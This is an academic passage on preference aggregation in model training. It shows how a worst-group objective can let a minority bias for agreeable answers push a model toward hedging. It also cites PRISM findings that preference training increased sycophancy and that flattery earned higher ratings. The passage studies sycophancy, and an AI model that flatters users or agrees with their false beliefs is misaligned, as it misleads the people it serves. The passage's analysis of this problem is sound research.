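If a developer mistakes a bias for a value, a worst-group (max-min) objective can give that bias a lot of influence, no matter how few people share it. Suppose 5% of annotators reward agreement with the user. When a user is wrong, the model can correct the mistake, hedge or agree. The majority's rewards for these are 3, 1 and −2, and the small group's are 0, 1 and 3. If the two scales are comparable, the max-min objective selects hedging. Compared with correcting the mistake, 95% of people lose 2 points each and 5% gain 1 point each. That loss might be acceptable if it protects a real minority. But if the small group only had a habit of choosing agreeable answers, its members might be worse off too, because they would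 also get fewer corrections.

The risk is realistic because people reward flattery in the short term. Kirk, Liu and colleagues found that models trained on PRISM preferences scored 0.5 points higher for sycophancy on a 10-point scale. Each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher out of 100, with length and other traits held constant. These were participants' expressed preferences, but Kirk, Liu and colleagues warn that the long-term effects on users may be harmful.

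The balance between the two mistakes can be put as a threshold. Let $p$ be the probability that a group reflects a value its members would endorse, $S$ the cost of ignoring the group if it does, and $B$ the cost of following it if it doesn't. Following the group has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{B}{S+B}.$$

If ignoring a real wish for short answers is three times as bad as making some answers needlessly brief, a developer can act on the wish when the probability that it is real is above 25%. If a group seems to want agreement with false medical beliefs, the harm of following a bias ($B$) might be nine times the harm of ignoring a real value ($S$), and the developer would need to be more than 90% sure. These weights are moral judgments that can't be inferred from the annotators' choices, but writing them down at least shows where two developers disagree.

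A developer can also limit the harm that mistakes cause. A setting for response length lets users ask for short answers directly, so the developer doesn't have to infer who wants them, and a mistake affects only the user who chose the setting. Serving each inferred group with its own model similarly limits the harm to other users, although the benefits may be modest. In *PRISM-X*, participants comparing first responses from four models chose the one tuned to them individually 31.8% of the time and the one tuned on everyone's pooled preferences 28.5% of the time. If a group rewards flattery, giving it a separate model would protect other users but expose the group's own members to even more flattery.
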